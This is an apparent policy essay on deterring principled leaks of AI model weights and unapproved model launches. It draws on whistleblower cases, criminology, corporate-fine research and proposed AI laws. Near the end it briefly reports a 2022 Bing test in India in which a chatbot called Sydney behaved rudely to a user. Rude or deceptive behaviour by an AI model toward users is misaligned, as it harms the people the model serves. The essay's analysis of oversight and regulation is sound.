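Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, began photocopying a secret 7,000-page history of American decisions about Vietnam in October 1969. "I expected to go to prison for life," he said in an interview published by WYSO (2011), and he had told Democracy Now! (2002) much the same. Hardly anyone had then been tried for leaking to the press, so he had few earlier punishments to go by. He followed the example of young men who went to prison rather than fight in Vietnam. After hearing one of them speak, he asked himself, "What can I do now that I am ready to go to prison?", according to Index on Censorship's *Daniel Ellsberg* (2021). The government jailed draft resisters partly to discourage others, but this encouraged Ellsberg to risk prison himself.

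Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison. A judge dismissed the case in 1973 after learning that President Nixon's agents had broken into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to the website WikiLeaks in 2010. Few leakers had gone to prison by then, and none for anything close to life. Ellsberg recalled in *You and I, Cassandra* that she told an acquaintance in messages that she didn't much mind life in prison or even execution, but dreaded seeing her photograph all over the world as a boy. This suggests she feared an informal sanction more than the formal ones. She wrote the messages after sending the files, though, so they are weak evidence of what she thought beforehand.

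A military judge sentenced Manning to 35 years in August 2013. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, and she left prison after serving seven years. In 2019 a federal judge jailed her again for refusing to testify against Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks (World Socialist Web Site, 2019). This punishment was certain and immediate, and she could have ended it at any time by testifying. She never testified, though she stayed in jail for most of a year and her fines grew to $256,000.

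Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave reporters a huge collection of files on government surveillance. The first stories appeared in June 2013, two months before Manning was sentenced but after Manning had spent three years in custody. Snowden predicted that officials would accuse him of violating the Espionage Act, and they soon did (TheBlaze, 2013). In a Guardian profile reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes, he said he was willing to give up a salary of about $200,000, his home and a life with his girlfriend. But he left the country before the stories appeared and has never stood trial. He evidently accepted losing his career and took some care to avoid prison.

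Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst, printed classified documents about drone strikes in early 2014 while working for a contractor. About six months earlier, Manning had received the heaviest sentence given to any American for leaking to the public. According to Hale's indictment, a reporter had also sent him an article about Snowden. Hale later wrote in a letter to his judge that he had decided "I ought to sacrifice my own life". In 2021 he received 45 months in prison.

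In May 2017, Reality Winner, another NSA contractor, mailed reporters a single report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems. She had told her sister she was on Snowden's side. She must have had some idea of the danger, but she sent the report anonymously and at first denied it to the FBI, then told the agents she hadn't been trying to be a Snowden. She received a 63-month prison sentence.

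Not all principled leakers welcome punishment. Only Ellsberg clearly expected to spend his life in prison and acted anyway, and the evidence for this is mostly interviews he gave decades later. He thought that most whistleblowers don't foresee how serious the consequences will be, and that Snowden was an exception. Long sentences have little effect on people who don't imagine serving them.

### Few leaks lead to a prosecution

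In 2013 the law professor David Pozen counted about a dozen prosecutions for leaking national security information to the press in all of US history. Fewer than 0.3% of the leaks that agencies had reported to the Justice Department or otherwise documented had led to an indictment. Yet when Harvard's Kennedy School surveyed senior officials in the mid-1980s, 42% said they had at some point felt it appropriate to leak to the press.

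Most leaks are small disclosures by senior people who want to promote a policy or undermine a rival, so the 0.3% chance of prosecution doesn't apply to Ellsberg, Manning or Snowden. Each of them released thousands of documents, and the government charged all three. They leaked even though the probability of prosecution for a leak on that scale was close to 1.

Pozen argued that the government tolerates most leaks because its leaders find them useful. Sagar (2013) replied that the executive branch wants to stop unauthorized leaks, but legal, technical and political limits prevent it. If an AI company's executives brief reporters about unreleased models, and the company then asks prosecutors to pursue a researcher who told a reporter about a failed safety test, the researcher's colleagues may well call that hypocrisy, whichever scholar is right about the government.

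Prosecutions of leakers have become more common. The American Constitution Society (2017) quotes an estimate that the Obama administration prosecuted more leakers than all earlier administrations combined. Snowden, Hale and Winner all leaked after those prosecutions began, though nobody knows how many other people the prosecutions discouraged.

### When punishment makes things worse

*Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (Sherman, 1993) argues that punishment increases crime when the offender sees the penalty as unfair and as an attack on the person rather than the act, has weak ties to whoever imposes it, and refuses to feel ashamed. An offender who has strong ties or admits to shame is more likely to be deterred.

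A principled leaker could easily meet Sherman's conditions. Prosecutors have used the Espionage Act to charge people who spoke to reporters, and the law's name sounds like a judgment of their character. An AI researcher may feel little loyalty to the company or the government but a great deal to other researchers. Sherman's theory predicts that punishment will deter if those researchers consider the leak disgraceful and provoke defiance if they consider it heroic, and a legislature has little control over their opinion.

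Braithwaite (2018), another criminologist, goes further and argues that defiance outweighs deterrence under most conditions. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with the evidence that visible police reduce theft, but thieves don't usually act for a cause, so that evidence may not apply to people who leak on principle.

The best-known test of backlash comes from Northern Ireland, where the conflict was far more violent than anything at an AI company. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examined six British measures against Irish republican attacks between 1969 and 1992, estimating whether the risk of another attack rose or fell after each one. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary, three measures were followed by more attacks, two had no apparent effect, and one, a surge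 of more than 30,000 troops, was followed by fewer.

The measures that seemed to backfire were the detention of nearly 2,000 suspects, the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar, and a policy that included treating jailed republicans as ordinary criminals instead of political prisoners. That policy clearly publicized the republican cause, because the prisoners' resistance to it led to the hunger strikes of 1981, in which ten men died, including one who had won a seat in Parliament from his cell.

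The study can't fully separate the effect of each measure from that of other events, since Britain acted when violence was already changing. The IRA also had recruits and a sympathetic community, while a leaker usually acts alone. Among AI staff, I expect backlash to mean fewer people helping investigators and an occasional imitator, rather than a wave of leaks.

Research on airline hijackers compares political offenders with ordinary ones more directly. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) covers 1,101 attempts from 1931 to 2003, with detailed records of the 828 before 1986. New attempts became less frequent after airports introduced metal detectors and posted officers at checkpoints, and fewer hijackers headed for Cuba once Cuba made hijacking a crime. Together, the policies reduced attempts by people without a terrorist purpose but had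 no significant effect on attempts by terrorists.

Dugan and colleagues also found that a cluster of successful hijackings led to more attempts, while a cluster of failures did not. They cite an earlier estimate by Robert Holden that each successful American hijacking for transportation inspired an average of 0.75 further attempts. If leaks spread in the same way, stopping an attempt to leak model weights would discourage imitators more than a heavy sentence after a successful leak, because there would be no success to imitate.

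Other evidence suggests that committed people do respond to consequences. Carson (2010), in *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, concluded that members of these groups weighed the morality of an act but also responded when legislation made the consequences worse, though not to the authorities' reactions to high-profile attacks. Many of these groups' crimes were secret acts of sabotage, so their members had reason to fear being caught. People who plan to give their names to a newspaper have already accepted that they will be caught.

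### Values that people refuse to trade

A *sacred value* is one that a person refuses to trade for any material benefit. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people with such values react to bargaining. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed compromise on an issue such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some, including 46% of the settlers, said they would never compromise, however great the benefit to their people.

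Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first demanded a painful compromise, the second added a material benefit such as $1 billion a year, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. The material benefit reduced opposition among people who merely disliked the compromise. Among those who had ruled out any compromise, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, while the symbolic concession reduced anger.

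The experiment tested offers but did not test threats. Ginges and colleagues suggest that attaching worse consequences to an action could also backfire, and *What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review, says the same of punishments, but the experiment doesn't show either effect. Someone insulted by an offer of money may still fear prison. The participants were also reacting to proposals on paper, and none of them had to act.

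Peers can influence people even on sacred values. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, an experiment with about 30 supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda, researchers told participants that their peers were less willing than they were to fight and die for a value. The participants were outraged, but they lowered their ratings of their own willingness, for sacred and ordinary values alike. A researcher ready to leak a model might similarly pay more attention to a respected friend than to a statute.

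### Long sentences for climate protesters

British courts have recently imposed prison terms of several years on nonviolent climate protesters, who resemble AI staff more than armed militants do. In 2024 Roger Hallam, a founder of Just Stop Oil, received five years for helping to plan a blockade of the motorway around London. An appeal court reduced it to four. The sociologist Benjamin Abrams told the Big Issue that it would be a mistake to see such sentences as serious deterrents.

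*Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,375 people on the British mailing list of Extinction Rebellion, another protest group. Those who had experienced surveillance, arrest, fines or jail were more willing to take part in rule-breaking protests, even after the researchers accounted for past participation. Expecting repression had no overall link to willingness. It was linked to more anger and contempt, which went with greater willingness, and to more fear, which went with less.

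The survey does not show that arrest emboldens people, because bolder people may get arrested more often. It also measured intentions rather than behavior. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed it, the respondents' median age was 63, and only about 1% of them had ever been in jail, so it provides almost no evidence about the effect of a four-year sentence.

Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in 2025, saying the government had met its demand for no new oil and gas licenses. But in Index on Censorship's *Just Stop Oil climate protests feel the chill* (2025), its spokesperson Mel Carrington said, "all our most radical people are in prison. So it does have an impact." Part of that impact is incapacitation, since people in prison can't block roads. Carrington also thought civil injunctions could be as intimidating as criminal charges, because people feared for their savings and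 jobs. The same article warned that harsh treatment could drive activists underground, where they would be less accountable.

Imprisoning people to keep them from reoffending (incapacitation) works much less well against leakers than against protesters, because a protest movement needs the same people to turn up again, while a leaker of model weights needs to succeed only once.

### The people who kept quiet

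Books and interviews about famous leakers are a badly biased sample. They cover people who leaked despite the threat of punishment and leave out anyone who thought about copying the files but decided not to risk prison. Relying on them can make the threat look ineffective even if it deters many people.

Leaks on principle are rare enough among US security clearance holders that deterrence could be preventing many of them. More than five million Americans held clearances in 2013, and the average from 2010 to 2017 was about 4.5 million a year. The best-known people who leaked on principle in that period were Manning, Snowden, Hale and Winner. Counting only these four, there was roughly one leaker for every nine million person-years. Friedersdorf reported a conversation with Snowden in which Ellsberg said he had waited 40 years for someone to make another disclosure on the scale of his own.

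At the same rate, a company with 3,000 insiders would have about a 1-in-3,000 chance of a principled leak each year. I wouldn't rely on that figure, because many clearance holders never see anything that troubles them, and the government screens them for loyalty. AI companies, by contrast, have hired many people who think the technology could kill everyone, and the companies' own leaders sometimes agree. Even if the rate were 100 times higher, the chance would be about 3% a year, so most staff who disapprove of their employer will never leak anything.

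But the low rate may not be due to fear of prison. Ellsberg observed that in almost every case the whistleblower's colleagues also knew of the wrongdoing and thought the public should know, but didn't think they should be the ones to tell. He said people would go along with almost anything "rather than be expelled from a group that they value". He gives more weight to losing friends than to going to prison, and there are no data that could separate the two.

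### What AI staff might leak for

There is no public record of anyone leaking a frontier model's weights on principle. Three beliefs could lead someone to consider it, and some people hold each of them.

Some people might leak a model because they believe powerful models should be open to all. In October 2023 the Mozilla Foundation published a statement arguing that openness makes AI safer, and more than 1,800 people eventually signed it, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Signing a statement is far less drastic than stealing an employer's files, and supporters of open models can work for a developer that publishes its own. The temptation to leak would be greater if a government banned open models, or if one company got far ahead of the rest.

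Another reason people leak on principle is that they believe the public needs a warning. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to punish staff who disclose risks publicly when other channels have failed, but added that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Although they cared enough to sign, fear of losing their jobs or reputations still affected what they did.

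Some people will accept very large losses to stay free to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. He did not leak any model weights. OpenAI later dropped the condition, and he kept the shares.

The third belief is that a model deserves moral consideration, or even freedom. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told The Washington Post that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. He had invited a lawyer to represent it, and he wanted Google to ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Lemoine published conversations with the model, and Google fired him. Far more people now talk to language models every day, and those models are much more capable and persuasive than LaMDA was.

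Each belief calls for a different kind of disclosure. A memo, a test result or a recording is enough to warn the public, and a journalist can remove the dangerous details first. Ellsberg withheld four volumes of the Vietnam study because he thought publishing them would do serious harm. Nobody can edit weights in this way, so someone who released them to prove that a model was dangerous would give everyone else access to the dangerous model.

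Releasing weights to free a model also makes little sense, because strangers could then run, retrain or delete as many copies as they liked. Only people who believe that models should be open have a strong reason to publish weights, and disclosing anything less would not satisfy them.

The law should therefore punish disclosing information much less severely than releasing weights. If a safety researcher faces the same 20 years for either, marginal deterrence disappears, and someone who has already sent a memo to a newspaper has less to lose by releasing the weights too. A harsh sentence would probably also attract more sympathy for someone who leaked a memo than for someone who released a model that criminals went on to use.

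### Other ways to speak out

Lawful ways of raising an alarm can make leaking less worthwhile. If reporting to a regulator would achieve a fraction c of the leaker's purpose with little personal harm, a leak would add only (1 − c) × M in value. An engineer with an M of $15 million and a net expected cost of $5 million would not leak if reporting achieved more than two-thirds of that purpose. For someone who believes models should be open, c is close to zero because a regulator would not publish the weights.

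Several famous leakers tried other routes first, or said they had. Ellsberg took the Vietnam study to antiwar senators, hoping they would make it public, but they turned him down, according to UMass Amherst's *Wouldn’t you go to prison to help end this war?*. Snowden said he had raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors (Common Dreams, 2014), but the NSA said it found only one relevant email, which contained a legal question.

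Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, complained through official channels about waste and surveillance, and later spoke to a reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with crimes that carried up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and served no time. Snowden has said that there would have been no Edward Snowden without Thomas Drake. The treatment of Drake, who had used official channels, seems to have encouraged Snowden's much larger leak.

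Existing law protects some AI staff who report concerns. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

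SB 53's protection against retaliation has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may not be protected. It also doesn't cover anyone who goes to the press.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to employees and contractors throughout the industry. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, failures to deal with serious dangers to the public, and security lapses that might let foreigners acquire the technology. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. The bill is still pending and, like SB 53, protects reports to the company and the government, not to newspapers.

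No study appears to have tested whether such laws reduce leaks. The nearest evidence is about lawsuits. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million internal reports at American companies and found that firms with more hotline use later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. But this may be because better-run firms have both busier hotlines and fewer scandals. I still expect protected channels to prevent some leaks by people who want to warn the public, provided that someone visibly acts on what they report. If complaints are ignored, the channel might do harm, because it gives frustrated employees evidence that lawful methods have failed.

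Employees can also object by resigning and speaking publicly, as two did in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risks surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

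Coxon got the kind of attention that Ellsberg wanted, and no one has reported that he or Robinson released any model weights. It is impossible to know whether either would have leaked if resigning had not been an option. But when a resignation can make the news, someone who wants to warn people has much less reason to commit a crime. A resignation without documents depends on the speaker's reputation, though, so it works better for senior staff than for an unknown junior engineer.

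Resignations also weaken detection. In October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If many of them do, fewer people inside will be able to recognize a dangerous shortcut or willing to report it.

Broad criminal liability could discourage employees who stay from reporting problems. Under the Sanders bill, an engineer who reported that a model had a forbidden ability might be admitting that they helped develop it, and would need a lawyer before using any hotline. A promise of immunity for people who report early would remove that obstacle, and the government would give up only the chance to prosecute a witness it needs.

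## Penalties for companies that deploy without approval

Becker's condition for offending, G > p × S (the gain exceeds the probability of punishment times its severity), should describe companies better than it describes most people. A company that launches a model without approval needs dozens of people to cooperate, leaves records of its decisions, and publicizes the launch. This makes the violation harder to hide than a leak by an engineer, who usually acts alone and hopes to stay anonymous. A company also has assets that a court can seize, and staff who can estimate in advance what a violation would cost.

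For a public launch, the chance of a penalty is

P(penalty) = P(someone notices) × P(a court finds a violation) × P(the government imposes the penalty)

The chance of detection is close to 1, because customers and rivals would notice a new frontier model within hours. The chance that the launch is then found illegal is high only if the law says plainly which models need approval. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, large developers must register with the government and publish a report on each new model, but they don't need approval to launch it. A launch becomes clearly illegal only once the government has issued an emergency order against it. The chance of punishment depends on whether officials are willing to punish a large and useful company, and research on other industries suggests that companies watch this closely.

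### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders are much less likely to notice a model that only the developer's staff use. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover internal use. Both that bill and California's SB 53 also call for regular reports on the risks of internal use, normally every three months, but these reports come from the company itself.

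Research on accounting fraud gives a rough idea of how much companies can hide. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of frauds at large American public companies come to light, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. The estimate relies on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its former clients, about a fifth of large public companies, had to find new auditors and faced suspicious investors and reporters. The paper compares how often frauds that began before the scandal surfaced at these companies and at others. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former clients, dividing the rate at other companies by the rate at former clients gives the share that normally comes to light. The scrutiny probably missed some frauds, so the true share is lower.

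Outside auditors check public companies, and some investors profit from exposing fraud. Nobody has a similar financial reason to investigate how an AI company uses an unreleased model. But hundreds of employees may know about the model, and any of them could report it.

A law that punishes unapproved launches but ignores internal use could make matters worse. A model that speeds up AI research may be worth more to its developer if kept in-house, because selling it would help competitors. A company that expects trouble getting approval could keep the model and use it to develop the next one. Delaney and colleagues add that staff sometimes use versions without the safety filters that customers get.

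### Inspections, fines and warnings

The broadest review of what deters companies, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), had discouraging results. It found 265 eligible studies of legal measures against corporate crime and combined those that reported usable figures. The table gives its main results for offending by companies. A positive number means that more of the measure was associated with less offending.

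| Measure | Studies | Average correlation | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment, such as fines | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulation, such as inspections | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures combined | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Only the combined measures had a statistically significant effect, and a correlation of 0.11 accounts for little more than 1% of the differences between companies. Another eight studies of regulation, which compared groups of companies, did find a large deterrent effect. Of the 25 averages Simpson and colleagues calculated across all their analyses, four were significant, compared with about one expected by chance alone. In the follow-up paper *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues again found that regulation was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies, and that the effect was inconsistent.

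These averages probably understate deterrence. Regulators inspect and fine the worst companies most, so a simple comparison can make inspections appear to cause violations. This targeting seems a likelier explanation for the negative number in the table than Simpson and colleagues' suggestion that heavy regulation might provoke defiance. The advantage of combined measures is also uncertain, since all six studies compared companies at one point in time.

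*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) dealt with the targeting problem much better. The study followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their water pollution every month. Employees could go to jail for falsifying a report, and the reported figures looked no different when an inspector was present. The regulators therefore knew about most violations, but they punished few of them. A government that has seen a company launch a model without approval is in a similar position, since it knows about the violation and must decide how to respond.

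Fining one additional mill reduced violations across the whole state by about two-thirds over the next year. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, so nearly all of the reduction came from the example the fine set. The example's effect fell to about 27% in the second year. Formal warnings and orders that cost the mills no money had no detectable effect.

The size of the fine mattered much less. Increasing the fine by 1% reduced violations by a further 0.11%. If the same relationship holds for bigger changes, doubling a fine would reduce violations by about 7%. *Certainty of Punishment* notes that laboratory experiments, unlike most field studies, have found severity to matter more.

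Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the wider research on pollution in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and concluded that enforcement consistently deters both the company it targets and others. In *Enforcement and over-compliance*, Shimshack and Ward found that even mills already within their limits often cut pollution further when regulators fined someone else.

Fines were a small part of what environmental enforcement cost companies in 2011. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), the US Environmental Protection Agency collected $168 million in fines that year, while its cases obliged companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution controls, more than a hundred times as much.

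Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and their lawyers would closely study the first penalty for an unapproved launch. If these companies respond as paper mills did, a moderate fine within weeks of the first violation would deter the others more than a huge maximum fine that nobody had ever paid. But a paper mill saves fairly little by exceeding its pollution limit for a month, so a modest fine can outweigh the gain, whereas an AI company could make hundreds of millions of dollars from an early launch. Regulators would also have few chances to show the industry that they enforce the rule, and the effect of a fine on the mills faded quickly.

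### Bad publicity

A company can lose far more from exposure than from the fine. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied American companies that regulators had pursued for misrepresenting their finances. When the news came out, share prices fell by more than the false accounts had inflated them. Karpoff and his co-authors attributed most of that additional loss to damaged reputation, and estimated the reputational loss at more than seven times the legal penalties.

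The law professor John Coffee (2022) argues in *Crime and the Corporation* that fines, even record ones, seldom affect a company's share price. Investors react when they first learn of the misconduct and have usually priced in the fine by the time it arrives. In July 2019, for example, newspapers reported that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission. That was about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, close to the 10% that ControlAI proposes for developers of superintelligence. Facebook had already warned investors to expect a fine of up to that size, and its shares rose.

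The threat of losing reputation also protects some victims much better than others. In a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies' market value fell by about the amount of their legal penalties, with little sign of a further loss from damaged reputation. Investors who have been lied to will demand better terms next time, but people living downstream of a factory usually aren't its customers, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

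The same distinction between harm to customers and harm to others should apply to AI. Customers will avoid a model that deletes their files or deceives them. They have much less reason to leave a model that works well for them but helps a stranger make a weapon, at least until a disaster happens. Legal penalties are most necessary for risks to people other than customers, because the market will not penalize companies for those risks.

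### Ten million dollars a day

The FRONTIER Act sets a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order. How large a burden that is depends on the company. The table uses three round revenue figures for a company that sells mainly AI, because AI developers' revenues have grown so quickly that any single figure soon goes out of date. The first row uses the minimum revenue for the Act's largest class of developer, and the last row is Alphabet, Google's parent company, which took in about $400 billion in 2025.

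| Yearly revenue | Revenue per day | $10 million as a share of a day's revenue | Fine of 10% of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.7 billion | $4.6 million | 219% | $170 million |
| $20 billion | $55 million | 18% | $2 billion |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 7% | $5 billion |
| $100 billion | $274 million | 4% | $10 billion |
| $400 billion | $1.1 billion | 1% | $40 billion |

A flat daily penalty would ruin the smallest company in this group and barely inconvenience the largest. A fine of 10% of annual turnover equals about 36 days of revenue for any company, but it is harshest for companies like Alphabet, whose turnover comes mostly from other products.

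Suppose a developer with $50 billion a year in revenue can launch a month before a rival by defying an order. The new model raises its sales by 20% during that month, and half of the extra revenue is profit. The company gains $13.7 million a day, or $411 million in 30 days. If it pays the maximum of $300 million for a single continuing violation, it still comes out $111 million ahead. If some of the new customers stay and bring in another $1 billion in profit over the following years, the gain before the penalty is $1.41 billion, and the daily penalty would have to be $47 million to cancel it.

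A $5 billion fine would deter the same company if the chance of paying it in full was above 28%. But courts and regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the company expected to pay only a tenth of it, or $500 million, the launch would be worthwhile even when punishment was certain.

The Act's other civil penalties are smaller. Operating without registering costs $10,000 a day, which the company in the example earns in about six seconds. Failing to publish a required report could cost up to $1 million a day.

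A company probably couldn't defy an order for a month, though. Once the government shows that a company is violating an emergency order, or is about to, the court must order it to comply, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. If a judge stopped the launch after five days, the company would have made about $69 million, owed up to $50 million, and lost most of the billion dollars that a month's lead was worth. The order also applies to modified versions of the model, so the company couldn't relaunch it under another name. For a company that depends on cloud providers and large business customers, a court order is a stronger deterrent than the fine because those providers and customers can read it too.

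Provisional orders lapse after at most 45 days, and final orders after 90 unless the government renews them. A company might therefore prefer to wait, or to fight the order in court, which takes time but carries no penalty. Either choice would be a success for the law, since its purpose is to stop the launch rather than to collect penalties.

### Would a government dissolve an AI company?

According to MeriTalk, the Sanders bill's "corporate death penalty" would revoke a company's charter and permanently bar it from doing business. On paper, this is the most severe corporate penalty. If the developer in the example were worth $500 billion, a chance of dissolution of about 1 in 350 would make its expected loss larger than the $1.41 billion it could gain from launching early.

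Lawyers took the phrase from the Arthur Andersen case. Prosecutors accused the firm of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. They offered to defer prosecution, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, but Andersen refused. A jury convicted it in June 2002. According to Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited*, the fine was only $500,000, but Andersen agreed to stop auditing public companies, which effectively closed the business, and about 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed.

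Andersen's collapse was very unusual. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, found no publicly traded company that failed because of a criminal conviction between 2001 and 2010. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* reports that of 51 convicted companies, 36 were still trading under the same name on the same exchange, 11 had merged or found a buyer on good terms, and four had failed for reasons unrelated to their convictions.

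Prosecutors chose which companies to charge, however, and they may have spared the ones most likely to collapse. Markoff makes an exception for companies whose core business depends on not having a conviction, such as auditors. An AI developer that needed a federal charter to operate, as the Sanders bill would require, would be another example. Markoff's finding shows that an ordinary conviction rarely puts a company out of business unintentionally, but it can't show what would happen if a government set out to close one.

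The government's behavior after Andersen is more informative. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four large accounting firms that remained, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters, and the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution in return for $456 million. The attorney general explained that convicting an organization can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. Under federal guidance, prosecutors should now consider such damage before charging a company, NBC New York reported, though the risk of damage alone doesn't rule out a prosecution.

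The campaign group Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* identified 38 companies that had received lenient agreements more than once, 36 of which had been among the world's 2,000 largest public companies. Large companies have more employees who might break the law, so this doesn't prove favoritism. Alexander and Arlen point out that critics have not tested their assumption that such agreements damage a company's reputation less than a conviction does. But an executive at a leading AI company would reasonably conclude that prosecutors negotiate with very large companies.

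A government that uses a developer's models in its own agencies has another reason to hesitate before dissolving the company. In February 2026, during a dispute over military uses of AI, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. He was willing to hurt a leading developer, though the military could not stop using its products immediately. Dissolving a company would be a bigger step than canceling its contracts, and would leave the government more dependent on the remaining suppliers. It might also let China take the lead in AI, a risk Trump has cited in opposing strict regulation.

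Dissolving an AI company wouldn't make its technology disappear. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen closed, many of its partners took their clients to rival firms. An AI company's researchers could do the same with what they know, and somebody would have to destroy or guard the model weights. The threat of dissolution would be weakest against a developer close to bankruptcy, because its owners would have little left to lose. A threat to suspend one model is much easier to believe, and the government could carry it out without putting thousands of people out of work.

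### Prosecuting the executives

Shareholders pay a company's fine, but executives decide whether to break the law. An executive who owns 0.1% of the developer in the example would bear about $5 million of a $5 billion fine. If launching first would save that person's job or bring a $20 million bonus, the executive could benefit from breaking the law even if it badly hurt the company. Dyck and colleagues give this as a reason managers commit fraud even when the company loses more than it gains.

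Prison punishes executives personally, because a company can pay their legal bills but can't serve their sentences. The threat can also be more effective when defiance requires many people, since any of them could refuse or tell the authorities. Suppose that defying an emergency order requires eight people to cooperate. If each has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting the plan, the chance that all eight go along is 0.95^8, or 66%. If the threat of prison raises each person's chance of doing so to 20%, the chance that all eight go along falls to 17%. This calculation assumes that they decide independently. Real colleagues influence one another, so a confident chief executive might persuade the whole group to go along, or a respected engineer might stop the plan by refusing.

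Direct evidence on whether punishment deters individuals is limited. In Simpson and colleagues' review, eleven studies of punishment and individual offending gave an average correlation of 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some studies in the review asked people what they would do in an imaginary situation. Combined measures had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.10. Serious prosecutions of chief executives are too rare for anyone to measure their effect on other executives.

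Prison sentences for executives are rare partly because large companies divide up both decisions and knowledge. In 2010 an explosion killed 29 men at a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy. Prosecutors charged its chief executive, Don Blankenship, with offenses that carried up to 30 years in prison. The jury acquitted him of the felonies and convicted him only of conspiring to willfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanor. The judge gave him the maximum sentence of one year. As in Linwei Ding's case, prosecutors couldn't prove the charges that carried the longest sentences.

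The FRONTIER Act's criminal offense avoids much of this difficulty because the executives will have seen the order. It applies to anyone who willfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation, as well as to those who carry it out. A law could do something similar for ordinary launches by requiring a named executive to sign a statement that the model had the necessary approval.

Broader offenses may encourage executives to stay ignorant. If launching a model is a crime only when the executive knows it has a forbidden ability, a cautious lawyer may advise against running the test that would reveal it. The Sanders bill covers recklessness, so deliberate ignorance wouldn't be a safe defense, but prosecutors would still have to prove what the executive had chosen not to learn.

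### GPT-4 in India and GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to approve such releases, and it had not approved this one. The test became widely known only in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo described it to The New York Times. Microsoft at first denied using an OpenAI model, then confirmed that it had and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), one of OpenAI's directors heard about the breach from an employee, just after a long meeting of OpenAI's own board at which nobody had mentioned it.

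The violation was not easy to detect, even though the model had been released to the public. In November 2022 a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about a rude Bing chatbot called Sydney, possibly because of these tests, but hardly anyone outside the company paid attention. Users can tell that a chatbot is behaving strangely without knowing which model it uses or who was supposed to approve it. To detect a similar violation today, a regulator would need a register of models in use, including those in small trials.

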